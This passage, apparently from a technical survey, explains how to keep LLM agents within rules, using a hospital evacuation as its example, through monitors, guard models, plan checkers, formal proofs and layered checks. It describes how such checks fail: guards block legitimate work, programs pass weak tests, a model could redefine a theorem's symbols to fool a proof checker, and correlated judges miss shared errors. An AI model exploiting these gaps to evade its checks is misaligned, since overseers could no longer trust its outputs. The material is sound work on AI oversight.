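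Blocking an action does not undo the ones before it. Suppose staff have moved patient 3 onto a portable ventilator with two hours of battery and taken the patient down to the ambulance bay. The monitor then blocks the drive because it would push the crew's shift past 12 hours. Nobody has broken a rule, but the patient is on battery power in a bay that is about to flood.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) calls such leftovers "unintended execution side effects" and counts an agent's run as reliable only if it leaves none, whatever the outcome. The usual remedy is compensation, an action that offsets an earlier one, such as taking the patient back to the ward. Wang and colleagues point out that compensation can itself fail. Retrying the blocked or failed action is safe only if there is evidence that it did not happen the first time, or if doing it twice is harmless. *Always-On Agents*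 (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that few systems can undo effects outside their own software.

It is better to avoid starting a sequence that cannot finish. Agent-C's solver gives only limited help, because it tests whether some series of future calls would satisfy the rules, not whether an ambulance will be free or whether the model will ever propose those calls. The hospital could add a stricter rule that staff may not disconnect a patient from the ward's ventilator until the system has reserved a crew with enough hours left, a trained nurse and a bed. It could also use an early warning system like the monitor in *ProbGuard* (2025), which uses records of past runs to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe and raises an alert when that probability falls below a threshold. This leaves more time to react, but the estimate is less reliable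 when the present run differs from past ones.

### Prompts, training penalties and guard models

Prompt instructions and training penalties change the scores the model computes for each token. They can make a forbidden action very unlikely, but they can't reduce its probability to exactly zero as a mask does, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities, exp(z/T), is positive for every finite score z. Suppose a training penalty cuts the chance of a violation from 1% to 0.1% per action. If violations are independent, about 9.5% of plans with 100 actions will still contain at least one.

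Instructions can also be unreliable. In *Harness as an Asset*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4o an engineering task with contradictory requirements. The model detected the contradiction 90% of the time when the prompt included a hint to check for one, and never without the hint. When Zhang added material from unrelated fields to the prompt, Claude Opus 4 broke the same safety rule in all 20 trials. Newer models may do better, but an operator would have to retest after every change of model or prompt.

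A guard model is a second language model that checks whether each proposed action complies with the policy. Kamath and colleagues compared a guard model called DynaGuard with two monitors that apply rules in code. In each case, the agent was Qwen3-32B, working on the retail tasks with the policy in its prompt.

| Added safeguard | Tasks in which the agent followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
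|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard (guard model) | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec (rules in code) | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C (rules in code) | 100% | 53.3% |

DynaGuard doubled the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, but the agent completed far fewer tasks, probably because the guard blocked a lot of legitimate work. Simulated users who tried to get the agent to do something harmful succeeded in 10 of 51 runs with DynaGuard and 7 of 51 without it. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the guard helped against these attempts. AgentSpec scored lower than Agent-C because its rules cannot refer to the data in the shop's systems.

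Any guard that works from imperfect signals must trade off missed violations against blocked good actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) treats the guard as a statistical test, in which the operator sets a tolerable miss rate and looks for the guard that blocks the fewest good actions at that rate.

Soft layers are most useful in front of a hard one. Rodríguez and Sánchez had a language model explain each of the shield's corrections to the model that planned the robot's moves, and repeated unsafe proposals fell by 59%. The shield still had to correct the rest, but fewer corrections mean fewer interruptions to the plan.

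### Which rules, and who wrote them

In *VerAct* (Nguyen Vu Nguyen, listed for the ICLR 2026 conference), a language model proposes actions and a symbolic program checks them. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, the system succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. The success rate with guardrails made of generated code was only 15.4%. When a language model did the checking instead of the symbolic program, performance fell by 41%, mainly because of confusion about time and arithmetic errors. But GPT-5 judged plans almost perfectly in tests by Ramani and colleagues, so how well a language model checks plans depends on the model and the task.

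VerAct's count of zero violations covers only the constraints in its symbolic program. Nguyen's abstract mentions medication limits, financial thresholds and operational prerequisites, but does not state who wrote the rules or whether anyone else reviewed them. Unless there is a proof that the checker is sound and that every action passes through it, the true violation rate could also be slightly above zero, since any test is finite. About one episode in five failed even though the system broke no rule.

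*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, October 2025) describes a robot planner that combines a language model with a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a stated goal. The language model first turns the task into a formal goal. If the classical planner finds a complete plan, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the language model proposes one action at a time, and the classical planner checks that action's preconditions. If the preconditions do not hold, the classical planner looks for steps that would make them true.

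The researchers tested the system on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on 16 harder tasks of their own. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Tasks and language model | Language model alone | With precondition checks | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (134 tasks), GPT-4o-mini | 35.1% | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| ALFWorld (134 tasks), GPT-4o | 61.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
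| Harder tasks (16), GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Harder tasks (16), GPT-4o | 31.2% | 75.0% | 93.8% |

The 99% on ALFWorld came mostly from the classical planner, whose complete plans supplied 77% to 81% of the actions. On the harder tasks, its complete plans supplied only 2% to 6% of the actions, and another 29% to 35% were steps it added to meet the preconditions of the language model's proposals. In the simulations, the system received exact information about the state of every object, which a hospital would not have. On a real four-legged robot, the full system completed all ten test tasks, compared with five for the language model alone and three for the classical planner alone.

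A human expert wrote the preconditions and effects of each action in PDDL. These rules describe when an action is possible. A typical rule would require a fridge to be open before the robot puts a bowl inside, but would not specify whether the bowl belongs there. The language model still writes the goal, so if it misreads the task, the classical planner will find a valid plan for the wrong goal.

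A constraint layer enforces flawed rules as strictly as good ones. Zhang recommends locking a set of rules once it has passed its tests, so that neither the agent nor ordinary users can change it during operation. Loosening a rule then requires a formal approval process that leaves a record. Progent, a monitor that Wang and colleagues describe, can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. The hospital would need to decide before the flood who may extend a crew's shift past 12 hours, and make sure that person can be reached at night.

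## Checking a finished plan and trying again

A check on the whole plan can catch omissions, which a runtime monitor cannot. Before any ambulance moves, a program can read the draft, find that patient 17 is missing and send the draft back to the model. Engineers call this *generate-and-test*. It suits work with irreversible actions, because throwing away a draft wastes only time.

### The loop

For the evacuation, the loop would run like this:

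1. Software writes a prompt with the patient list, the bed register, the roster, the rules and the required format, and the model drafts a plan.
2. A format check tests whether the draft is a complete table that the other checks can read.
3. Separate checks count patients, beds, nurses and crew hours. Each one passes the draft or lists its faults, such as 11 patients for ten beds at the northern hospital.
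4. If every check passes the draft, the software releases it.
5. Otherwise, the software adds the draft and its faults to the prompt, and the model tries again.
6. After a fixed number of drafts, perhaps ten, the software stops and hands the case to the coordinator.

Without a limit, the loop would run forever whenever the model could not find a valid plan. Reaching the limit does not show that no valid plan exists. Showing that requires a different tool, such as the SMT solver that can prove 35 beds are too few for 40 patients.

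Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) named this design LLM-Modulo in *Position*. They argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans reliably, and cited tests in which only about 12% of GPT-4's plans both ran without errors and reached the goal. But the models were good at suggesting ideas, so the paper proposed having a model supply candidate plans to a set of outside checkers. If every checker is sound and together they cover the whole specification, the loop never releases a plan that violates the specification, however poor the model is. However, it can release a plan only if the model drafts a valid one.

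The original proposal included few results. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) later tested the loop on scheduling tasks. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested it with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Both papers allowed at most ten rounds.

| Task | Model | Solved with one draft | Solved with checks and retries |
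|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Trips through several cities | GPT-4o | 3.4% | 40.0% |
| Finding a meeting time | GPT-4o | 56.1% | 83.3% |
| Travel itineraries | o1-preview | 10% | 65% |
| Stacking blocks, 20 or more steps | o1-preview | 23.6% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | o1-preview | 12.7% | 43.6% |

These models are now far behind the best, so the table is mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much the benefit depends on the task. With GPT-4o, the loop still produced no itinerary for about three quarters of the travel requests. Gundawar and colleagues also used the benchmarks' own grading code as their checkers, so no released plan could count as wrong, whereas a hospital has no such code to check its plans.

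The table leaves out Fast Downward, a classical planner. Valmeekam and colleagues report that on the standard block-stacking puzzles, it solved every case in about 0.12 seconds on a personal computer, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds and solved 97.8%. If the hospital can describe the whole evacuation formally, it should try a classical planner or a solver first. A language model is more useful when part of the problem exists only in words, or when the solver is too slow or its language cannot express the rules. A checker can then still enforce the rules the hospital has formalized.

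The software's feedback to the model also matters. When GPT-4o-mini scheduled meetings, Gundawar and colleagues found that naming only the first fault worked about as well as listing all of them, and both worked better than rejecting the plan without giving a reason. For travel itineraries, they also tried deleting options that a check had ruled out, such as a flat with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.1% to 36.1% but barely helped GPT-4o-mini. The hospital could likewise remove a full hospital from the options in the next prompt.

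### How well newer models plan without a checker

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) tested three families of models on new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners, and checked every plan with a validation program. One model solved 234 of 360 tasks, and GPT-5 did about as well as the classical planners in the comparison. GPT-3.5 solved none. The models did worse when the task descriptions used meaningless names, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still did about as well as the strongest classical planners.

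The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, and later models probably do better. But more than a third of these tasks went unsolved (234 of 360, or 65%, were solved), and a wrong plan can look just like a right one. Plans from better models still need to be checked, although how good the check has to be depends on the model.

### How far to trust an accepted plan

Suppose a share p of drafts is valid. The checker passes a valid draft with probability t and an invalid one with probability f, so f is the false accept rate and 1 − t is the false reject rate. Of all drafts, a share pt is valid and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is invalid and passes. The probability that an accepted plan is valid is therefore

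`pt / (pt + (1 - p)f)`

and the residual error rate is one minus this. Take a checker that passes 95% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones. If 60% of drafts are valid, the formula gives 0.57/0.61, or 93%. If only 20% are valid, it gives 0.19/0.27, or 70%.

Before the check, there are p/(1 − p) valid drafts for every invalid one. The check multiplies that ratio by t/f, which is 9.5 here. If the hospital wants 99% of accepted plans to be valid, it needs 99 valid plans for every invalid one. With t still at 95%, the checker can then pass at most about 1.4% of invalid drafts if 60% of drafts are valid, and 0.24% if 20% are.

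A sound checker has f = 0, so the formula gives 1 whenever the model can produce a valid plan. The false reject rate then affects only how many drafts the loop needs.

Retries do not change the formula's answer for a fixed task. If the model starts afresh each time, the tenth draft is as likely to be valid as the first, and the checker is as likely to be wrong about it. More attempts only make it more likely that the loop releases something. For a task on which 20% of drafts are valid, the results would be:

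| Checker and limit | Valid plan released | Invalid plan released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 10%, one draft | 19.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
| f = 10%, up to ten drafts | 67.3% | 28.4% | 4.3% |
| f = 0, up to ten drafts | 87.8% | 0% | 12.2% |

In the first two rows, 70% of released plans are valid. The retries turned most of the empty results into plans, but three in ten of those plans are wrong. The worst case is a task with no valid plan, such as assigning 40 patients to 35 beds, because every acceptance is an error. A checker that passes 10% of invalid drafts has a 65% chance of accepting at least one of ten drafts. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 block puzzles with no solution, it identified 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54.

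Feedback breaks the assumption that every draft is alike. It should raise p, but it can also raise f. Suppose the checker reports that ambulance 4 has no ventilator nurse, and the model then assigns the nurse from ambulance 2 to both vehicles. If the specification has no rule against assigning one nurse to two vehicles, the revised plan passes.

### Why later acceptances are worse

A real system meets easy and hard tasks. The easy ones tend to pass within a few drafts and leave the loop, so the drafts that pass later come mostly from hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 60% of drafts valid, and half are hard, with 20% valid. With the same checker as before, the quality of accepted plans falls with each attempt:

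| Attempt on which the plan passed | Share valid | Valid plans per invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 79% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 74% | 2.8 |

In the long run the share approaches 70%, the figure for hard tasks alone. An operator should therefore record the number of attempts with each plan because, unless the checker is sound, a plan that passed on the ninth draft deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

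*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on short programming tasks. The checker was the small set of tests that came with each task. A much larger set of hidden tests then determined which accepted programs were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 on another. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

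The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. The formula predicts some difference even if the tests catch every model's errors equally well, because weaker models have a lower p. Stroebl and colleagues suspect the difference also arises because weaker models write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. If a strong model's first drafts are right more often than a weak model's accepted programs, no number of retries will let the weak model catch up.

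They then scored a correct program as 1 point, a wrong program that passed as a loss of a set number of points, and giving up as 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even though the calculation did not penalize computing use. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

The table above shows why. Another attempt is worth making only if the number of valid plans per invalid plan exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of 4, the imaginary system should stop after its second attempt, because the ratio drops to 3.9 on the third. A hospital's penalty would be much higher. If a wrong evacuation plan does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, this checker isn't accurate enough to justify releasing even the easy plans, for which the ratio is about 14.

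The best limit on attempts varied a lot between models. Errors rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The models are old and the tasks are all programming, so the results don't show that five is the best limit for other models or other kinds of work. A hospital would have to estimate its own limit from plans whose true quality it knows.

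### When a model checks its own plan

Where no program can check a rule, the obvious substitute is to ask the model whether its plan is right. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this by having GPT-4 both write and check the answers, for up to 15 rounds, on 100 cases of each of four puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Blocksworld is about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names. For comparison, they also ran the loop with a sound checker, which either named the first fault or gave no feedback and let GPT-4 try the original prompt again.

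| Puzzle | One draft | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker names a fault | Sound checker, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking made the results worse on three of the four puzzles, mainly because of false rejects. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans. It then replaced correct answers with new attempts that were usually wrong, and often kept doing so until the rounds ran out. In graph colouring, it passed 4.2% of valid answers and 6.5% of invalid ones, so t/f was below 1 and its approval was weak evidence that a colouring was wrong.

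Blocksworld was the exception. GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of valid plans there and wrongly accepted 19% of invalid ones. Initially, 40% of drafts were valid. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the formula would give 75% valid plans among those accepted, but the loop reached only 55%. If the plans accepted later were for harder puzzles, that would explain part of the gap. Bad advice may explain more of it, because GPT-4's critiques often described faults that did not exist.

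The last column of the table shows that, with a sound checker, asking again did about as well as naming the fault in two of the puzzles. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker, rather than from feedback. Blocksworld fits that conclusion less well, since naming the fault solved 87% of cases and asking again solved 68%.

Shim and Wei (2026), in *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, got a much better result on route planning. GPT-4-Turbo planned tours of several cities under rules such as visiting every city once and returning to the right starting point. With verification, 95.38% of 800 routes were valid, compared with 85.63% without it, which cut the share of invalid routes by about two thirds.

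Part of the explanation may be that the two groups used different kinds of check. For three of the four types of route problem, Shim and Wei had written the rules in advance as mathematical inequalities that could be used to test a route. If a route broke a rule, the next prompt named that rule. The model had to work out the rules and check its own answer only for the fourth type, a mixture of new problems. Shim and Wei describe the whole procedure as self-verification and give one combined figure, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the model's own judgement.

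The initial share of valid drafts also differed widely. If 86% of drafts are valid, a false reject does little harm, because the next draft will probably be valid too. Even if a check rejected half the valid routes and passed a fifth of the invalid ones, about 94% of the accepted routes would be valid. With 16% valid drafts, as in graph colouring, the same check would leave 32%. Self-checking helped on only one puzzle, Blocksworld, where GPT-4 started with the highest share of valid drafts, which fits this explanation.

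The rules may also have been easier to check. A model can check that a tour visits each of ten cities once by comparing two short lists, but to check a colouring it has to go through every link in the network, and GPT-4 sometimes invented links. Size also affected route planning. Most of the models Shim and Wei tried struggled to produce valid routes for more than 15 to 20 cities, though the verification step still detected the violations.

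No experiment separates these explanations, since the two groups used different tasks and different versions of GPT-4. Separating them would require running both kinds of check on the same drafts and reporting false accepts and false rejects for each. The newer GPT-5 judged plans almost perfectly in the tests by Ramani and colleagues, so GPT-4's poor results do not show a permanent limit. The hospital still has no reason to rely on a model's judgement for bed counts and crew hours, because a short program can do the arithmetic.

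### Proving the planner correct

All these loops check one plan at a time. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead had a model write a program that produces plans, and then prove that the program works for every valid case. If the proof holds, p is 1, so the program needs no retries and the formula for accepted plans is no longer needed.

In one example puzzle, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten all the loose nuts. He finds spanners on the way, each of which breaks after one use. The strategy is to pick up every spanner and use a different one for each nut. A test can show that this works with 5 nuts or 50, while a proof covers every number of nuts, but only under stated conditions, such as that there are at least as many spanners as nuts and that the path never loops back.

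The method has four steps:

1. An ordinary program translates the PDDL rules into Lean, the same way every time.
2. GPT-5.6-Sol turns a known strategy into a Lean program, which has to solve six small test cases.
3. The model writes a proof that, for every valid starting state and goal, each action in the program's plan is possible when its turn comes and the last one achieves the goal.
4. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proof. If it finds an error, the model revises the proof.

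This is also generate-and-test, but the model generates a proof instead of a plan, and a sound checker tests it. The model succeeded in 12 of 13 planning domains, and the successful runs took between 9 and 54 minutes. In the thirteenth, a transport problem, it found no proof, although its program solved all the easy and medium cases in a standard test set. That program may be correct, but it lacks the guarantee a proof would provide.

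A model that has to satisfy a proof checker can produce code that passes without proving the intended claim, for example by changing what a symbol in the theorem means. Stein and colleagues therefore reject custom notation, require the theorem to appear word for word, allow only Lean's standard axioms, and recheck the finished file from scratch. A hospital that buys a "proved" planner should ask about these precautions, because a successful check gives little assurance if the theorem is not the one the hospital wanted.

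People also have to define a valid case. For an evacuation, the definition would have to require enough beds, nurses and vehicles, since no proof can exist if some valid cases are impossible. The theorem would not apply on a night with 35 beds for 40 patients, so the hospital would need a quick test of these requirements before each use. The current method also covers only a simple part of PDDL, with conditions that are either true or false and no action costs. It would have to be extended to handle crew hours and departure times.

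### When actions can fail

The proofs and the block puzzles assume that every action has a known result. But ambulances can get stuck, so a plan that is valid under this assumption can still fail. *Probabilistic model checking* represents each action as a set of possible outcomes with probabilities. A program then calculates the probability that the whole plan satisfies a rule, and the specification sets the lowest acceptable probability.

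*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) applied this to plans that react to events. In the main test, a robot on a grid must visit three places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move works with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. Among other requirements, the robot must reach each place with probability at least 0.8.

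The language model writes an ordered list of rules, because a fixed list of moves would fail the first time the robot slipped. A typical rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its goal, unless the robot could slip into the obstacle's path. The model checker PRISM then calculates the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement. If a probability is too low, the language model receives a description of the situations in which the robot is most likely to get into trouble and the rule that led there. In one example, the specification required a probability of 0.8, so the system rejected a set of rules that reached 0.793 and generated another that reached 0.822.

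The tests used maps that the model had not seen, many of them larger than the training maps. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the rules passed on an average of 91.3% of the randomly generated maps and 89.4% of the patterned ones. The best alternative without a language model passed on 77.0% and 60.2%, and the language model's first attempts passed on 76.2% and 43.1%. Before each run, the system checks the rules again on the actual map. If they fail, it makes a new attempt or postpones the run.

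Feedback mattered more here than in the puzzles that Stechly and colleagues used. When the model started over each time without a report of why its rules had failed, the share of random maps that passed fell from 91.3% to 77.0%. A single missing condition can make a rule list miss its target by less than one percentage point. Feedback may have helped because a report of the situation in which the rules failed makes that condition easier to find.

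In long games of Pac-Man, the requirement was to keep the chance of being caught at or below 56%. No method passed the check, which correctly rejected rules that fell short. For the shorter of the two test lengths, even perfect play would have met the requirement by less than one percentage point.

In the hospital example, suppose patient 3's ventilator battery lasts two hours. The drive north usually takes 50 minutes, but there is a 5% chance that a blocked road makes it take 130. If the rules require a 99% chance that the patient arrives before the battery runs out, the plan fails because that chance is only 95%. Adding a spare battery that works 90% of the time cuts the chance of losing power to 0.5%, so the plan passes.

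Whether a plan passes depends on the wording of the requirement as well as the calculation. If all six ventilated patients travel north separately and the road is blocked for all of them, the chance that at least one loses power is 2.3%, although each patient's risk is 0.5%. This plan would meet a requirement that each patient have a 99% chance of keeping power, but not a requirement that there be a 99% chance of all six keeping it.

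Arya and colleagues assume that the probabilities are exact, but no hospital has exact figures for a flood. Records from dry days would understate the chance of a blocked road, and the checker would then calculate a precise result from the wrong number. The coordinator can still find the highest chance of a blocked road at which the plan passes, which is 10% for patient 3. If the fire service puts the chance at 20%, the ambulance needs a second spare battery or another route.

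## Checking in stages

The evacuation plan can fail in ways that no single check would catch. A trip may lack a departure time, two trips that are each valid may need the same nurse at the same time, and a bed may go to another patient an hour after the plan passes its checks. Engineers therefore check the plan at several points, from the first draft to the moment an ambulance leaves.

### What each stage can see

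| Stage | A fault it can catch | A fault it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the draft | Trip 7 has no departure time | Trip 7 carries a ventilated patient without a trained nurse |
| Single actions | Trip 7 has no trained nurse | Trips 7 and 9 use the same nurse at 14:00 |
| Whole plan | Trips 7 and 9 share a nurse, or patient 17 has no trip | The northern hospital's last bed goes to another patient at 13:30 |
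| Each action at run time | The bed has gone | The plan separates a confused patient from the daughter who calms him, which no written rule forbids |
| Human review | The separation from the daughter | One wrong digit among 100 entries |

A program that reads the whole plan could also run the checks from the first two stages. Separate stages still help because a rejection then shows where the fault is. If trip 7 has no nurse, the model can rewrite trip 7 and keep the rest.

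When a plan must pass every check, the order of the checks doesn't affect which plans pass, but it greatly affects how much work checking takes. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per plan and programs would reject 40 of every 100 plans, running the programs first saves the reviewer 400 minutes for every 100 plans. The usual order is therefore programs, then language models, then people.

Although human review comes last in the table, the reviewer must see the plan before the first irreversible action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends mandatory human review for such actions, in addition to several independent controls. In the evacuation, the coordinator would approve the plan before staff disconnect anyone from a ward ventilator. If the monitor later blocked a departure, it would alert the coordinator.

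*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a separate verifier for the original request, for its breakdown into subtasks, and for each step. At each level, a program checks first and a language model judges only what the program has passed. The agent cannot overrule a verdict. If a level runs out of retries, the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

One of their test questions asks for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where a certain man was born. The agent correctly found the birthplace, in Mexico, then looked for a navigator connected with that region and found the wrong person. Next it had to find who explored the east coast of "the region" from the previous step, but that step had returned a man's name, and the agent answered James Cook. Every step passed its own check because each answer was of the right type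 and appeared in a retrieved text. A check on whether the steps fit together could have rejected the chain for using a person where it needed a region, but the pilot version had no such check.

### Do separate layers have to certify separate properties?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe agent needs at least three layers, each certifying a different property. The first checks the plan against the user's instructions and the policy, before any sensor or register supplies current facts. The second checks whether the system may act under present conditions. The third monitors the action, such as a robot's speed and grip force. They conclude that no single layer can certify all three properties, because each depends on information that arrives only at its own stage.

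The point about timing is sound, but the number of layers depends partly on how they are defined. One program that ran at noon, again at each departure and continuously on the road could use all the information, and Bensalem and colleagues would count it as three layers inside one component. Checking the same property twice can still be useful. The nurse rule is worth checking on paper and again as the ambulance leaves, because the nurse may have been called away in between.

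The probabilities also combine differently when layers certify different properties, because all the properties have to hold. An excellent layer therefore cannot make up for a poor one. If each of three properties holds in 99% of runs, all three hold in at least 97% of runs, however the failures are related. Failures that coincide help here, and if they always fall in the same runs, all three properties hold in 99% of runs.

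Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter lower bound, but the formula is wrong. It adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together but does not subtract the probability that all three do. If all three layers fail together in 1% of runs and no layer fails in the rest, the formula gives a lower bound of 100% safe runs, when only 99% are safe. The simpler bound is correct, so an auditor should use that one.

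### How many bad plans get past several checks

When several checks look for the same fault, a bad plan gets through only if every one of them misses it. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of bad plans. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of bad plans get through all three.

Now suppose that all three checks always miss the same 5% of bad plans, perhaps because the roster lists an expired certificate as valid. Each check still misses 10% of bad plans overall, so it also misses another 5% that the other checks can catch. Almost none of these get past all three checks. About 5% of bad plans therefore remain, 50 times as many as the independent calculation predicts.

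The checks also reject some good plans. If each of the three independently rejects 5% of them, together they reject 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The following table applies these rates to 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are bad.

| Checks | Bad plans released | Good plans released | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Three, with independent misses | 0.2 | 686 | 0.03% |
| Three, with 5% of bad plans invisible to all | 10 | 686 | 1.4% |

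In the last row, the two extra checks rejected 74 good plans and reduced the residual error rate by less than half. A fourth check with the same blind spot would reject another 34 good plans and still leave about ten bad ones. A check that found half of the invisible plans and nothing else would cut the ten to about five. Such a check could be as simple as asking each nurse to show a certificate.

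Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for two checks. If they miss shares p1 and p2 of bad plans, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

`p1 × p2 + ρ × sqrt(p1(1 - p1) × p2(1 - p2))`

If two checks each miss 10% of bad plans and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both checks miss 1% + 2.7% = 3.7% of bad plans. The second check then misses 37% of the bad plans that got past the first, although it misses only 10% of all bad plans. The hospital should therefore test a second check on plans that the first has already passed. Without that test, it can assume only that the joint miss rate is no higher than the smaller of the two individual rates. For checks that miss 10% and 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% if they are independent but could be as high as 5% if they are not.

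### Evidence that checks fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority result, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

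Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out faults the programs had in common. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

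Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. About half the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities failed on the same cases.

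For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can cause errors when numbers are rounded. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. One explanation they suggested is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts.

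The result concerns one small program, written mostly by programmers with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method objected, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

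Language models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for shared developers and other common features.

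Some of that agreement must come from the questions, since some have a plausible wrong answer that misleads most models. Whatever the cause, a second model used as a check is likely to miss the mistakes it shares with the first. Kim and colleagues also used single models to grade others, and each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

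Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false statements, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for pairs in the same model family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The shared error rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so it's better to measure a particular pair than to choose by company.

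A large panel does not solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so by a standard formula the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges.

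"Wrong" here meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people differ, so some of the 51 may be matters of opinion, unlike whether a nurse is in two ambulances at once. An average can also hide the value of an unusual check. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that a signal from a different source of evidence may help in a small, identifiable group of cases while barely changing the panel's average independence. A phone call to the northern hospital is such a signal, because every program that reads the bed register will repeat the register's mistakes.

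Afoud and Wu suspect the same weakness in their own judges, which were copies of the model doing the work. They argue that such a judge shares the agent's blind spots and is least reliable in the same cases as the agent. This is plausible, but their pilot could not test it because no version of the system gave a confidently wrong final answer for a judge to miss.

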